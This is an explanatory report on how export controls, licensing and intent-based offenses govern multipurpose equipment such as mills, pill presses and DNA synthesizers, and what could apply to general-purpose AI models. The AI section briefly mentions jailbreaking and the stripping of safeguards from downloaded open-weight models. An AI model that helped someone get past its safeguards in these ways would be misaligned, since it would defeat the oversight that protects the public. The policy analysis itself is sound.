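# How law licenses equipment that can make many regulated things, and what could apply to general-purpose AI models

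## Why equipment with many possible outputs is hard to regulate

A five-axis milling machine is a computer-controlled tool that cuts solid metal into finished parts. The cutter and the workpiece can move along three straight axes and turn about two more at the same time, so the machine can cut a curved blade from a single block without anyone stopping it to reposition the block. Factories use these machines mainly to make aircraft parts, engines and car components. Watts, Bolton and Miller (2009) studied them for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office. Their report, *Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools*, also found more unusual uses in license applications, including making moulds for shoe soles and equipment for artificially inseminating cattle. The military uses it lists include making quiet propellers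 for submarines, small parts for gyroscopes and parts for nuclear weapons.

Some of the things a mill can cut have their own laws. American law treats a receiver, the part of a gun that houses the firing mechanism, as a firearm in itself. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives regulates receivers within the United States, and the Commerce Department controls their export under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Category 0—Nuclear Materials, Facilities, and Equipment [and Miscellaneous Items]*. A mill can also make parts for howitzers and mortars, which are on the US Munitions List, run by the State Department. Certain equipment for nuclear plants needs an export license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Federal drug law makes it a crime to cut a steel die for stamping another company's mark on a counterfeit tablet. Of these agencies, only Commerce has a rule about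 the mill itself, and that rule concerns exports.

Multipurpose equipment is a convenient name for tools like this, which have many lawful uses and can also make several things that the law regulates separately. Pill presses, 3D printers and DNA synthesizers fit the description, as mills do. The older and better-known term is dual use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (the EAR are the Export Administration Regulations) applies it to items that have both civil uses and military, terrorist or mass-destruction uses. The term suits a mill but fits a pill press poorly, because vitamins and fentanyl tablets are both civilian products. The fentanyl tablets are a problem because they are illegal and kill people.

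The official record suggests that nearly everyone who wants a machine with many possible outputs wants it for something lawful. Between 2001 and 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security processed 217 applications to export five-axis mills, grinders and related machines. It approved 184, returned 30, mostly because information was missing, and denied three. Across all goods, the Bureau denied 2 percent of 37,943 applications in fiscal 2023, according to the trade outlet Maritime Professional. These figures probably understate how many buyers have unlawful aims, because smugglers have little reason to apply. The Bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 records a 33-month prison sentence for money laundering in a case about a jig grinder, a precision machine tool, destined for Russia.

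An inspector also cannot tell from the machine what it will make next, because the controller moves the axes along whatever path the program sets, and the program for a receiver is a file much like the program for a shoe mould. The inspector can confirm that the machine is where the buyer promised it would be and can look at the part on the table that day, but the owner can load a different file the next day. The Bureau carried out 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment.

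### Where a rule can attach

A legislator who wants to keep milling machines away from missile makers, or pill presses away from drug traffickers, has at least seven places to put a rule.

- The tool's specifications: in 2009 American rules required an export license for any mill able to coordinate five axes, whoever the buyer was, outside some thirty mostly allied countries. This is capability listing.
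- The inputs: companies that distribute "List I" chemicals, which include precursors (chemicals from which someone can make a controlled drug), must register, according to the DEA's *Pill Press Resources*, a page of the US Drug Enforcement Administration.
- The user: sellers of synthetic DNA can check who a customer is before filling an order, a form of user vetting that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes among defenses against biological attack.
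- The intended use: a catch-all control can require a license for software on no list at all if it is going into a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, as SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains.
- The maker's business: anyone in the business of making or selling firearms needs a federal license, whatever machines stand in the workshop.
- The finished product: a howitzer is on the Munitions List however its maker produced it.
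- The tool's own software and electronics: companies such as Mori Seiki and Okuma have fitted machine tools with detectors that disable them if someone moves them from the place of installation.

Whether it is useful to regulate inputs, equipment or products depends on the trade. Fentanyl tablets require particular chemicals that have far fewer buyers than steel, so controls on inputs can catch some illegal production. Milling machines work on ordinary metal bar, and a register of everyone who buys it would list manufacturers in general. Rules based on a machine's specifications have to separate worrying machines from harmless ones, but a rule covering five-axis machines would also cover those used to make shoe moulds. Rules about the product apply only once the product exists and somebody finds it. In 2025 the DEA seized more than 47 million fake pills containing fentanyl, a figure that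 reflects both the extent of enforcement and the scale of the failure to prevent production.

A machine's own electronics can help enforce controls. A detector that keeps a mill from starting after it has been moved makes the mill useless to a smuggler, and Watts and colleagues add that internet-connected controllers let some manufacturers see what their customers are machining. But the same connection exposes customers' designs to theft, and the detector does not stop an owner from machining something prohibited without moving the mill. Preventing that would require blocking technology, which is software that checks every job and refuses the prohibited ones.

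### What a license, a registration, a report and an intent offense cost

Having chosen a place for the rule, the legislator still has to decide what it demands of people.

A license is permission that a person must have before acting. It gives an authority the most power, since officials can refuse, ask questions or attach conditions, but it also burdens the lawful user most, largely through delay. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State have roles in reviewing export applications alongside Commerce, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. In the years that Watts and colleagues studied, an application to export a five-axis machine took 70 calendar days on average, and roughly three and a half months if the machine was going to China. One Chinese customer gave up after the American seller had spent seven months getting a license, and also objected to the license's conditions.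 By their own estimates, producers lost $95.8 million in sales from 2005 to 2008, with a single company accounting for $65 million of the total.

Export license applicants still face long waits. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports an average of 62 days for about 30,500 applications of all kinds in 2025, up from 38 days in fiscal 2023. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, an early 2026 survey by a Washington research center, found much longer delays among the technology exporters who answered. Of these, 56 percent reported average reviews of more than 180 days, and more than half reported losing business. Only 31 firms gave substantive answers. They were recruited through trade associations with a stake in the matter, and about two-thirds were in semiconductors, where sales to China are contentious. The survey is therefore better evidence about slow cases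 than about a typical exporter's experience.

A registrant identifies itself on an official list and can then trade without asking permission for each sale. Its burden is mostly the initial paperwork and the risk of being removed from the list later. A report notifies an authority of a transaction. American drug law requires companies that make or distribute List I chemicals to register. Nobody needs a registration to own or sell a pill press, but manufacturers, distributors, importers and exporters of presses must keep a record of each regulated transaction and report it to the government. This means a form per sale for honest sellers and gives investigators records they can use to trace presses, but it doesn't usually stop the buyer from getting the press.

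An offense based on intent requires nothing of anyone in advance. Section 843 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to possess a tableting machine, or any equipment that may be used to make a controlled substance, "knowing, intending, or having reasonable cause to believe" that someone will use it to make one unlawfully. A first offense carries up to four years in prison, or ten if the aim is to make methamphetamine. Until Congress adopted the present wording in 1993, the clause covered a few named items and equipment "specially designed or modified" for making drugs, and the possessor had to intend to manufacture them. Without the design test, the clause can in principle cover a kitchen pot, and only the mental element keeps ordinary cooks from being liable.

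The law therefore places no burden on the lawful owner of a pot or a press. It burdens sellers slightly, because the phrase about reasonable cause applies to them too, and they cannot safely ignore a customer who strongly hints at an illegal purpose. The main drawback is that the state alone is responsible for detection. Police have to learn of the plan, and prosecutors have to prove the person's state of mind. If police learn of the plan late, the pills are already in circulation.

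### General-purpose AI models

The newest multipurpose equipment is software known as general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks, such as writing text and code, producing images or operating a computer, whereas earlier systems did one job. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) grouped AI with chemicals, biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology as dual-use fields, and pointed to export controls on cryptographic algorithms and network-security tools as a precedent to learn from and avoid.

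Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife whose uses nobody could list in advance, since even developers are often surprised by what their models can do. They point out that no single law governs ordinary knives. Governments restrict the carrying of certain blades, airports keep knives out of the cabin, hospitals count the scalpels after an operation, and the criminal law deals with stabbings. Each rule applies where a particular harm is likely and, one might add, where someone is present to apply it. It is much less obvious who could apply a rule when a person puts a question to an AI model.

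Products with many uses also fit poorly into existing legal categories. Export law covers software described on a control list and software "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a controlled item. SIPRI finds the second test hard to apply to models intended for many different applications, which may still end up in military systems. It warns that controlling every transfer of such models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. The "specially designed" test resembles the one that Congress abandoned for drug equipment in 1993. Congress replaced that with a test of intent, which works only if someone can find out what the user plans to do.

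Whether anyone can regulate what a general-purpose AI model produces depends on who holds the model. Such a model is a neural network, a program made of many simple calculating units arranged in layers. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, and the resulting numbers are the model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs very little by comparison.

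With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers, and customers send in requests over the internet. This is like a machine shop that takes orders, where the shop keeps the mill and can look at every drawing. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer who hosts a model can monitor usage, limit its rate, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards and withdraw the model.

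An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The developer loses control over each downloaded copy, and its new holder can duplicate it, retrain it for another purpose, remove its safeguards and pass the result on, all without the developer's knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese AI developer Z.AI helped to write, points out that the owner of a closed model can release its weights at any time, but no one can reverse the release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that users can get past built-in safeguards by jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model answers what it should refuse. Jailbreaking also works on hosted models, but the host can notice and respond.

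Downloadable models can be dangerous, but they also have lawful uses. Tse and colleagues list many: an organization can keep sensitive data on its own premises, outside researchers can audit the model, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it. They also note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, which for now concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. Downloadable and closed models can, however, be close in ability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an August 2025 OpenAI test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk, in which the company's downloadable gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of its leading closed models. This is one test in one field, but it suggests that who holds the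 weights can matter more to a regulator than what the model can do.

A government that wants to restrict a hosted model can order the company hosting it to limit access. In June 2026, the United States ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for everyone who was not a US national, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Such an order could not have recalled weights that strangers had already downloaded. Most of the older rules also depend on some fact about the equipment or the trade in it, such as a scarce input, a seller who meets the buyer, or a machine that its owner cannot easily copy. Applying any of these legal mechanisms to AI models therefore requires identifying the conditions it depends on and checking whether a model meets them.

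## Listing equipment by technical specification

An export control list describes goods, software and technical information in enough detail for a company to check its own products against it. If a product matches a description, the company may need a license to send it abroad, even when the buyer is a hospital or an airline. Officials consider the buyer only when they read the license application.

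### From an international list to a license decision

Most of the descriptions come from international regimes, which are informal groups of supplier countries that agree on what to restrict. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods of military value, the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers equipment useful for nuclear weapons, and the Australia Group covers chemical and biological equipment. The regimes don't issue licenses. Member governments write the agreed entries into their own law, copying the wording closely. The 2019 version of the European list (Council of the EU) lists machine tools under the same number as the American list, with the same accuracy test. *Trading Emerging Technologies* (Jones, 2021) explains that since 2004 a Security Council resolution has also obliged every UN member to regulate transfers of goods that non-state actors could use for weapons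 of mass destruction.

That number is 2B001. On the American version of the list, the Commerce Control List, it is called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The 2 stands for materials processing and the B for production and test equipment. A D would mean software, and an E would mean technology. The digit after the letter usually indicates the reason for the control: 0 for national security, 2 for nuclear weapons, and 3 for chemical and biological weapons.

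*The Commerce Control List*, published in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets out a fixed order for classifying a product. The exporter first checks the State Department's Munitions List and stops if the product is on it. Otherwise the exporter finds the right category and product group, checks the entries for military and space items, and then reads the ordinary entries one by one. A product that matches no entry is labeled EAR99 and usually ships without a license, unless an end-use control applies.

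A product that matches an entry is controlled for the reasons listed in that entry. The exporter looks up those reasons in a chart of countries. If one is marked for the destination, the sale needs a license unless an exception applies. Some entries have an exception for low-value shipments, but 2B001 does not. The departments that review applications have standing groups for particular dangers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the State Department chairs one group for nuclear goods and another, the Shield, for chemical and biological goods.

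### The entry for machine tools

ECCN 2B001 begins by describing machine tools that cut metals, ceramics or composites and that, according to the manufacturer's specifications, "can be equipped with" numerical control. A machine therefore still fits this description if the exporter ships it without its computer. Most of the entry's remaining criteria depend on two numbers.

One specification is the number of contouring axes, which are the axes that the machine can move together during a cut. A spindle that tilts counts as a rotary axis. A second slide parallel to an existing one does not add to the count.

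The other is unidirectional positioning repeatability, which measures how closely the machine returns to the same point when it approaches from the same side. A smaller figure is better. The unit is the micrometer, a thousandth of a millimeter, and a human hair is roughly 70 micrometers thick.

| Machine | Travel of the axis | In 2B001 if repeatability is at or below |
|---|---|---|
| Lathe, two or more contouring axes | under 1 m | 0.9 µm |
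| | 1 m or more | 1.1 µm |
| Mill, three linear axes and one rotary | under 1 m | 0.9 µm |
| | 1 m or more | 1.1 µm |
| Mill, five or more contouring axes | under 1 m | 0.9 µm |
| | 1 m to under 4 m | 1.4 µm |
| | 4 m or more | 6.0 µm |

One linear axis that meets the figure is enough. Grinders have similar thresholds. The list uses different measures for some other machines. It covers deep-hole drills that can bore deeper than five meters, and certain spark-erosion machines with two rotary contouring axes, regardless of their precision.

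The manufacturer supplies the repeatability figure. It may test each machine, or it may select five machines of a model, measure every linear axis under an international standard and use the averages as the stated values for the whole model. If an unlisted model's figure is within 0.7 micrometers of a threshold, the manufacturer should have to reaffirm it every eighteen months.

The notes then exclude some machines from the entry because they can make only one kind of thing. Machines limited to making gears have their own entry. 2B001 also excludes machines limited to making crankshafts or camshafts, cutting tools, extruder worms (the screws that push plastic through a die), engraved or faceted jewelry parts, or dental prostheses. It excludes a lathe for contact lenses if the lathe's controller accepts only ophthalmic software and the lathe has no vacuum chuck to hold other work.

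Under these notes, versatility can bring a machine under control. If two mills both have five axes and a repeatability of 0.8 micrometers, 2B001 excludes the one that can make only dental crowns and covers the one that can make crowns and many other things. Another note says that a machine that can both turn and mill must be assessed against the criteria for lathes and those for mills, even if it also has a 3D-printing head. A mill that can make almost anything still falls outside 2B001 if it is too imprecise.

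Going by the wording, the five-axis crown mill is exempt from the national-security entry but may still fall under 2B201, the nuclear entry, which follows the Nuclear Suppliers Group. That entry covers any mill with five contouring axes, or with two rotary ones, at almost any level of precision. It excludes a five-axis mill for imprecision only if the mill has more than two meters of travel along an axis and an accuracy worse than 22.5 micrometers along that axis. Its list of single-purpose exceptions is also shorter and doesn't include jewelry or dental work.

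### Classifying one machine

Suppose a company builds a mill with three linear axes and a table that rotates and tilts, and its controller coordinates all five motions. The longest axis travels 0.8 meters. The stated repeatability is 1.3 micrometers on every linear axis. The positioning accuracy is 5 micrometers, which measures how far the machine ends up from where the program sent it.

The mill is not in 2B001, because its repeatability is worse than the 0.9 micrometers required for machines with less than a meter of travel. The exporter then checks 2B201, which is controlled for nuclear reasons. The mill's accuracy of 5 micrometers fails that entry's 4.5-micrometer test, but its five contouring axes are enough by themselves to place it there. Its repeatability is also close enough to the 2B001 threshold that the rule about reaffirming the figure every eighteen months applies.

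Small changes in the design move it to other entries.

| Version | Contouring axes | Longest travel | Repeatability | Accuracy | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0.8 m | 1.3 µm | 5 µm | 2B201 |
| Longer bed | 5 | 1.2 m | 1.3 µm | 5 µm | 2B001 |
| Table rotates but cannot tilt | 4 | 0.8 m | 1.3 µm | 5 µm | 2B991 |

The longer version is no more precise than the original, but it faces national-security controls as well as nuclear ones because the threshold is looser over longer distances, where precision is harder to achieve. The version without the tilt falls under 2B991, a residual entry with anti-terrorism controls only, and can be exported to most countries without a license if no sanction or end-use rule applies. This gives a manufacturer that wants to sell widely a reason to leave out the tilt.

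### Chemical and biological equipment

ECCN 2B350 lists chemical reactors by size and material, because many of the chemicals that go into nerve and blister agents corrode ordinary steel. Precision would be a poor test for this equipment. A reactor is on the list if it holds more than 100 liters and less than 20,000, and if every surface that touches the chemicals is made of certain resistant materials, including glass, titanium, tantalum, zirconium, fluoropolymers and alloys with more than 40 percent nickel. Gaskets and other replaceable seals don't count. Pumps, valves, heat exchangers and distillation columns have comparable tests.

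Manufacturers of medicines and fine chemicals buy the same vessels because their ingredients are also corrosive. The entry exempts civil equipment only if it is specially designed for a civil use, such as food processing or water purification, and its design makes it unsuitable for handling weapon precursors. A reactor designed for a drug company meets the first condition but will often fail the second, because the features that let it handle corrosive drug ingredients also let it handle precursors.

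ECCN 2B352 controls biological equipment based on its scale and whether it protects the operator. It covers fermenters of 20 liters or more that can grow microorganisms or cells without releasing an aerosol. It also covers spray dryers that have a capacity within a set range, can be sterilized in place, and can produce particles of 10 micrometers or less, which are small enough to inhale. The entry covers a sealed isolator "regardless of its intended use", except for some medical isolators.

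The same entry covers nucleic acid synthesizers, machines that build DNA or RNA from a digital sequence. A synthesizer is on the list if it is at least partly automated and its design allows it to make continuous strands longer than 1,500 bases with an error rate below 5 percent in a single run. A companion entry, 2D352, covers software for these machines that can design and build working genetic elements. Both entries describe what the equipment can do, so the classification is the same whether a customer enters a gene for insulin or part of a virus. Detecting the viral sequence is left to screening.

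### Software and technology

The lists also cover drawings and control programs, because a buyer who could not import a listed machine might import these instead. ECCN 2D002 covers software that enables a controller to coordinate more than four axes. ECCN 2D001 covers software "specially designed" or modified for the listed machines, but a note exempts part-programming software, which generates the cutting instructions for particular parts. The law therefore restricts software that lets a mill use a fifth axis, but not the software that determines what the mill cuts.

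BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) explain the long legal definition of "specially designed" as a catch followed by a release. The definition catches an item if, as a result of its development, it has properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance or function in the entry. It also catches parts, accessories and software for use in or with a listed item, but then releases some of them. Screws and springs are always released. A part is released if an equivalent one is already used in an ordinary product in production. For example, a civil aircraft's fuel pump still counts as equivalent if it is reshaped only to fit a military aircraft. A part or program is also released if its developer made it for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind, and can prove this with documents from the time, such as design notes or marketing plans.

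BIS uses a garage door opener to illustrate when equipment counts as "specially designed". One entry covers equipment specially designed to set off explosives electrically, and somebody could use a garage door opener to send the signal. But the opener is not specially designed for this, because it has a short range and simple encoding, and none of its properties are peculiar to detonation. A device with a longer range, protection against interference and signals specific to blasting caps would count as specially designed.

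In this law, technology means information needed to develop, make or use something. The usual test for technology is whether it is "required". The regulations give the example of a product that needs a license only if it runs at 400 megahertz or above. Production methods A, B and C together reach 399 megahertz, and adding D and E takes the product past 400. Only D and E are "required", even though nobody could build the product without A, B and C.

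General-purpose items often fail both tests because, like method A, they are not peculiarly responsible for any of the things they contribute to. SIPRI concludes that basic machine-learning algorithms would in most cases not be "required", even if the finished model that uses them needed a license. It expects the tests to work better later in development, because people who select and label training data for a military task leave signs of their purpose in the data. However, governments differ in how strictly they interpret "specially designed".

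The release for general-purpose software depends on what the developer intended, which is a weakness for anyone worried about capability. A program that performs a dangerous task very well can qualify if nobody set out to make it do so. The garage door opener is a fairly harmless example because it works poorly as a detonator, but a general-purpose program may do the specialized job well.

Regulators can avoid both tests by naming the software directly. In January 2020 the United States listed software for training neural networks to find objects in satellite images and similar data. The entry covered only software that had a graphical interface for picking out examples, normalized their scale, color and rotation, trained the network on them, and then identified objects by matching rotational patterns. The listing was temporary, with a final expiry date of January 6, 2023. The government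 also listed AI model weights in a much broader entry, which it later deleted.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

The best-known failure of a machine tool control involved a list entry that was clear enough. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*, a Soviet trade organization with links to the KGB obtained advanced milling machines for cutting submarine propellers in the early 1980s. Smoother propellers make less noise, which makes a submarine harder to track. The Western allies coordinated their embargo on such goods through CoCom, a voluntary committee with no enforcement power.

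The machines came from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba. Tech Monitor, summarizing an investigation by the *New York Times*, reported that the machine it exported in 1983 was far more complex than the one described in the export documents. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned company, supplied the computer controls because the Soviet buyers insisted on it. The whole contract was worth less than $18 million.

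Officials in Tokyo were misled by the paperwork, not mistaken about the technology. Japan's system depended on firms to file truthful applications, the National Academies found, and it had run for more than three decades without major controversy. The diversion became public years after the machines had arrived. According to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*, an insider's account, Norway admitted violations in early 1987 and Japan did so by July, after months of delay. Both governments then tightened licensing and enforcement, but the Soviet Union already had the mills, and the changes could not reverse the quieting of its propellers.

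### Machine tools in Russia since 2022

Russia has again been buying Western machine tools for its arms industry, despite sanctions that go well beyond the ordinary lists. False descriptions may play some part, but most of the documented routes depend on resale. C4ADS (2024), a Washington research group, found brokers in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates supplying new and used machines. Some of the machines went to Russian subsidiaries of foreign toolmakers that had supposedly left the country.

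Customs data in Ukrainska Pravda's *Machine tools for war* (2026) show that at least $1.2 million worth of equipment from a plant in Pleszew, Poland, owned by the German-Japanese group DMG Mori, reached Russia between the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and November 2024. In VSquare's companion investigation (2026), reporters tried to get a machine from Pleszew to Russia through a Turkish intermediary and concluded that evading the sanctions was simple. The $1.2 million is a small sum, perhaps the price of a few machines, but the Toshiba contract was not large either.

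According to Militarnyi's *Turkish Intermediaries Facilitate Supply of European Machine Tools to Russia's Defense Industry*, DMG Mori responded by fitting every machine since January 1, 2024 with a detector that disables the machine if it is relocated. The company cannot track older machines that lack the detector, which are the ones used-equipment dealers have in stock.

Estimates of the total are much larger and less certain. Euromaidan Press' *Russia acquires European and Chinese machine tools worth $18 billion* reports an estimate by Ukraine's Economic Security Council of Russia's purchases from Europe and China for weapons production. The Council has an interest in showing that Russia evades sanctions, and a total that includes Chinese machines is a poor measure of how well Western export controls work. Its more useful finding is that EU restrictions do not fully cover what European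 manufacturers' subsidiaries do in Turkey and Asia.

Investigators are still finding new cases. ASIS International's *Austria Reveals Network to Circumvent Sanctions* reports that in August 2026 Austria's domestic intelligence agency exposed a firm set up to supply Russia with computer-controlled machines and metalworking tools. All this evidence concerns machines that got past the controls. It proves that the controls can be evaded, but it can't show how much they still prevent, because it doesn't cover buyers who gave up, paid double or settled for a worse machine.

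### Aging thresholds and foreign suppliers

Numerical thresholds become outdated as manufacturers improve. Ordinary factory equipment reaches figures that once distinguished the most advanced military equipment, and a list that nobody updates comes to cover much of the market. The regimes therefore revise their lists regularly. After the 2017 Wassenaar meeting, BIS amended fifty American entries, including 2B001. But the process is slow. BIS's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) brought the last of the changes that members agreed in December 2019 into American law fifteen months later. For machine tools, the Nuclear Suppliers Group still uses accuracy values from a 1988 measuring standard, and the American drafters had to convert them, changing 6 micrometers to 4.5.

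How quickly a threshold becomes outdated depends on what it measures. The materials test for chemical reactors should last, because corrosive chemicals will still attack steel in twenty years. Thresholds for the length and error rate of synthetic DNA need much more frequent review, because both figures keep improving, as the precision of milling machines does.

Broad wording can also cause problems from the start. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar members to list "intrusion software", meaning tools for breaking into computers. When the United States tried to implement the entry, industry objected so strongly that the government withdrew its rule and went back to negotiate. According to Jones, the members agreed on narrower language with broad exemptions in 2017.

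Foreign availability is the more serious objection. If a buyer can get an equivalent machine from a country outside the agreement, domestic manufacturers lose a sale and the buyer still gets the equipment. Under the American statute of 2018, officials considering a new control on an emerging technology must weigh how far the technology has developed abroad, how the control would affect its development in the United States, and how well the control would limit its spread (Cremean, *AI Export Controls*, 2025).

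Russia is an example of such substitution. Before 2022 it bought its high-precision machine tools mainly from Germany, Switzerland and Japan, and The Insider reports that Taiwanese and South Korean manufacturers filled the gap after sanctions. Chinese machines are also available, since China has not joined the sanctions, but some depend on foreign parts. According to StateWatch, a Ukrainian organization, factories in China build German and Japanese controllers into locally made bodies and sell the machines as Chinese. A regulator could in principle restrict this trade by limiting the supply of controllers, which fewer companies make, but Siemens and Fanuc have shown little willingness to give up China, one of the world's largest markets for machine tools.

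Governments usually respond to foreign availability by trying to get more supplier countries to adopt the same entry, but this can fail because the regimes work by consensus. Jones records unsuccessful attempts to list 3D-printing equipment in the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2014 and in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. Russia belongs to both groups, and to Wassenaar. The United States now has its own entry, 2B910, for printers that make metal parts with a laser, electron beam or electric arc, in a vacuum or inert gas, and that monitor and correct the work during printing. The entry requires a license for every destination, with an exception for countries that have adopted an equivalent control. This lets willing governments coordinate without full consensus, though supplier countries that don't adopt the control remain free to sell.

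### The conditions that listing depends on

Listing works best when a dangerous use requires a property that most lawful uses do not, and when an engineer can measure that property before the sale. For example, making quiet propellers requires extreme precision over a large workpiece, which few shoe moulds need. When lawful users need the same property, as drug companies need corrosion-resistant reactors, the list still identifies the equipment but doesn't help the licensing officer tell good buyers from bad ones.

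The property also has to stay the same after classification. If a customer could turn an unlisted mill into a listed one by downloading a file, the maker's factory measurement would be of little use for classifying it. A mill's axes and slides are hard to change, so one test on five machines can be enough to classify a whole model. Electronics are easier to upgrade, so the American list has separate entries for control software and for circuit boards that raise a machine's performance.

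Listing also needs cooperation from nearly every country with a capable supplier, and officials who compare the machine with its paperwork when it leaves and after it arrives. Toshiba's mills got through because nobody at the port made that comparison. The machines from Pleszew show how much harder control becomes after the first sale, even though a mill weighs several tons, has a serial number and can be in only one factory at a time.

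## Controlling the end use and the end user

A four-axis mill that falls outside both the national-security and the nuclear entries can still cut parts for a missile. End-use controls address such cases by requiring a license based on what the buyer will do with an item or who the buyer is, even if the item is on no list. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, traces the American versions to the early 1990s, when the government wanted to regulate widely available goods that were useful for making missiles or nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. These controls are now in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations.

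### From an ordinary machine to a license requirement

Suppose an American manufacturer receives an order for that mill from an engineering firm abroad. The manufacturer first has to check whether American export law covers the machine. The law covers anything that leaves the United States, American goods already abroad, and some foreign goods that contain American parts or depend on American technology. A dealer in Istanbul who resells the mill therefore has to follow the same rules as the manufacturer.

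The manufacturer then compares the order with the uses and users in Part 744.

| Section | What triggers the license requirement | Items covered |
|---|---|---|
| 744.2 | Nuclear explosives and some civil nuclear activities | Any |
| 744.3 | Rockets, missiles and certain drones | Any |
| 744.4 | Chemical or biological weapons | Any |
| 744.21 | Military uses and users in certain countries | Any for Russia; a fixed list for China |
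| 744.22 | Military intelligence in China, Russia, Burma, Venezuela and countries such as Iran | Any |
| 744.23 | Supercomputers and advanced chipmaking in certain countries | Depends on the use |
| 744.24 | Large data centers serving companies based in China and similar places | Advanced chips and related items |

The sections that cover any item are called catch-all controls, and they apply to screws as well as mills. If several sections apply to the same buyer, BIS requires the exporter to satisfy all of them. Indirect uses also count, so an exporter needs a license for a mill even if the buyer will use it only to make molds for a missile's nose cone.

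Section 744.6 restricts people's conduct rather than goods. American citizens, residents and companies may not support the making of these weapons anywhere in the world, whatever tools they use. CSET gives the example of an American who uses an AI model to help develop a biological weapon. That would violate the section even if the model were foreign or free for anyone to download.

### What counts as knowledge

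The catch-all sections apply when the exporter has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. The regulations define knowledge to include both certainty or near-certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness if the exporter consciously disregarded or deliberately avoided the facts. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog, the high-probability test has been in the export rules since 1996, and prosecutors also use it under American law on bribing foreign officials, against companies that pay bribes through agents.

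The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* tells exporters to apply the definition by looking for red flags, which are abnormal circumstances suggesting that the goods are going to the wrong use, user or country. Its examples include a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers, a buyer who offers cash for something very expensive, and a buyer who turns down installation and training that buyers would normally want.

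A seller who has checked and sees no red flags can generally take the buyer's word without inquiring further, but must resolve any red flag before shipping. This keeps the burden low for most honest trade, but a buyer with a plausible story and an ordinary order may face no questions.

### Lists of named parties

A seller can check a buyer's name more easily than its purpose, and Part 744 contains Bureau of Industry and Security lists for checking names. The Entity List names organizations for which some or all items require a license, the Military End-User List names military buyers, and the Unverified List names companies when officials have been unable to confirm their good faith. The Entity List includes Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip designer that allegedly sought American items for military modernization.

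These lists can bring ordinary goods under control. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty for selling Huawei more than seven million hard drives without a license. The drives needed one because Huawei was on the Entity List.

Listed companies can also buy through subsidiaries with different names. In 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, explains that the shares of several listed parents count together, and that even a significant minority stake is a red flag. That November, BIS suspended the rule until November 9, 2026, unless it extends the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Even during the suspension, an exporter can't assume that a company is safe because its own name isn't on the list, since its owners may still be a reason to ask questions.

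### "Is informed" letters

BIS can also impose a license requirement by sending a company a letter that names certain items, destinations or customers and states that the transactions could involve a prohibited use. The company then needs a license for those transactions, even if it suspected nothing. Officials can give the notice orally if they follow it with a letter within two working days. Goods already in transit must also stop, according to the text reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Control Policy*. A company that has not received a letter is still responsible for what it knows.

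In August 2022 Nvidia received such a letter, which barred it from selling its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia without a license. BIS cited the risk of military use. That October BIS published general rules that imposed many of the same restrictions. In June 2026 Commerce again acted by letter, this time against Anthropic.

BIS can issue a letter much faster than a regulation, and officials don't have to write a technical definition that fits a whole industry. But the letter binds only its recipient. A competitor selling an equivalent product may not know the letter exists, and a buyer can turn to that competitor until BIS sends more letters or publishes a rule.

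### The European catch-all

Article 4 of the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation covers unlisted items in a similar way. An exporter needs authorization once the national authority has told it that the goods are or may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles that can deliver them. The article also covers military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods exported illegally from the EU.

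A European exporter that becomes aware on its own that its goods are intended for one of these uses must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a license. An American exporter with the same knowledge needs a license automatically. The European procedure gives companies a clear official answer and governments a report of the suspicious order. But unlike the American definition, the European text does not spell out what counts as awareness. Member states may also require authorization when the exporter merely has grounds for suspicion, so the duty can vary within the single market.

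### Chemical weapons defined by purpose

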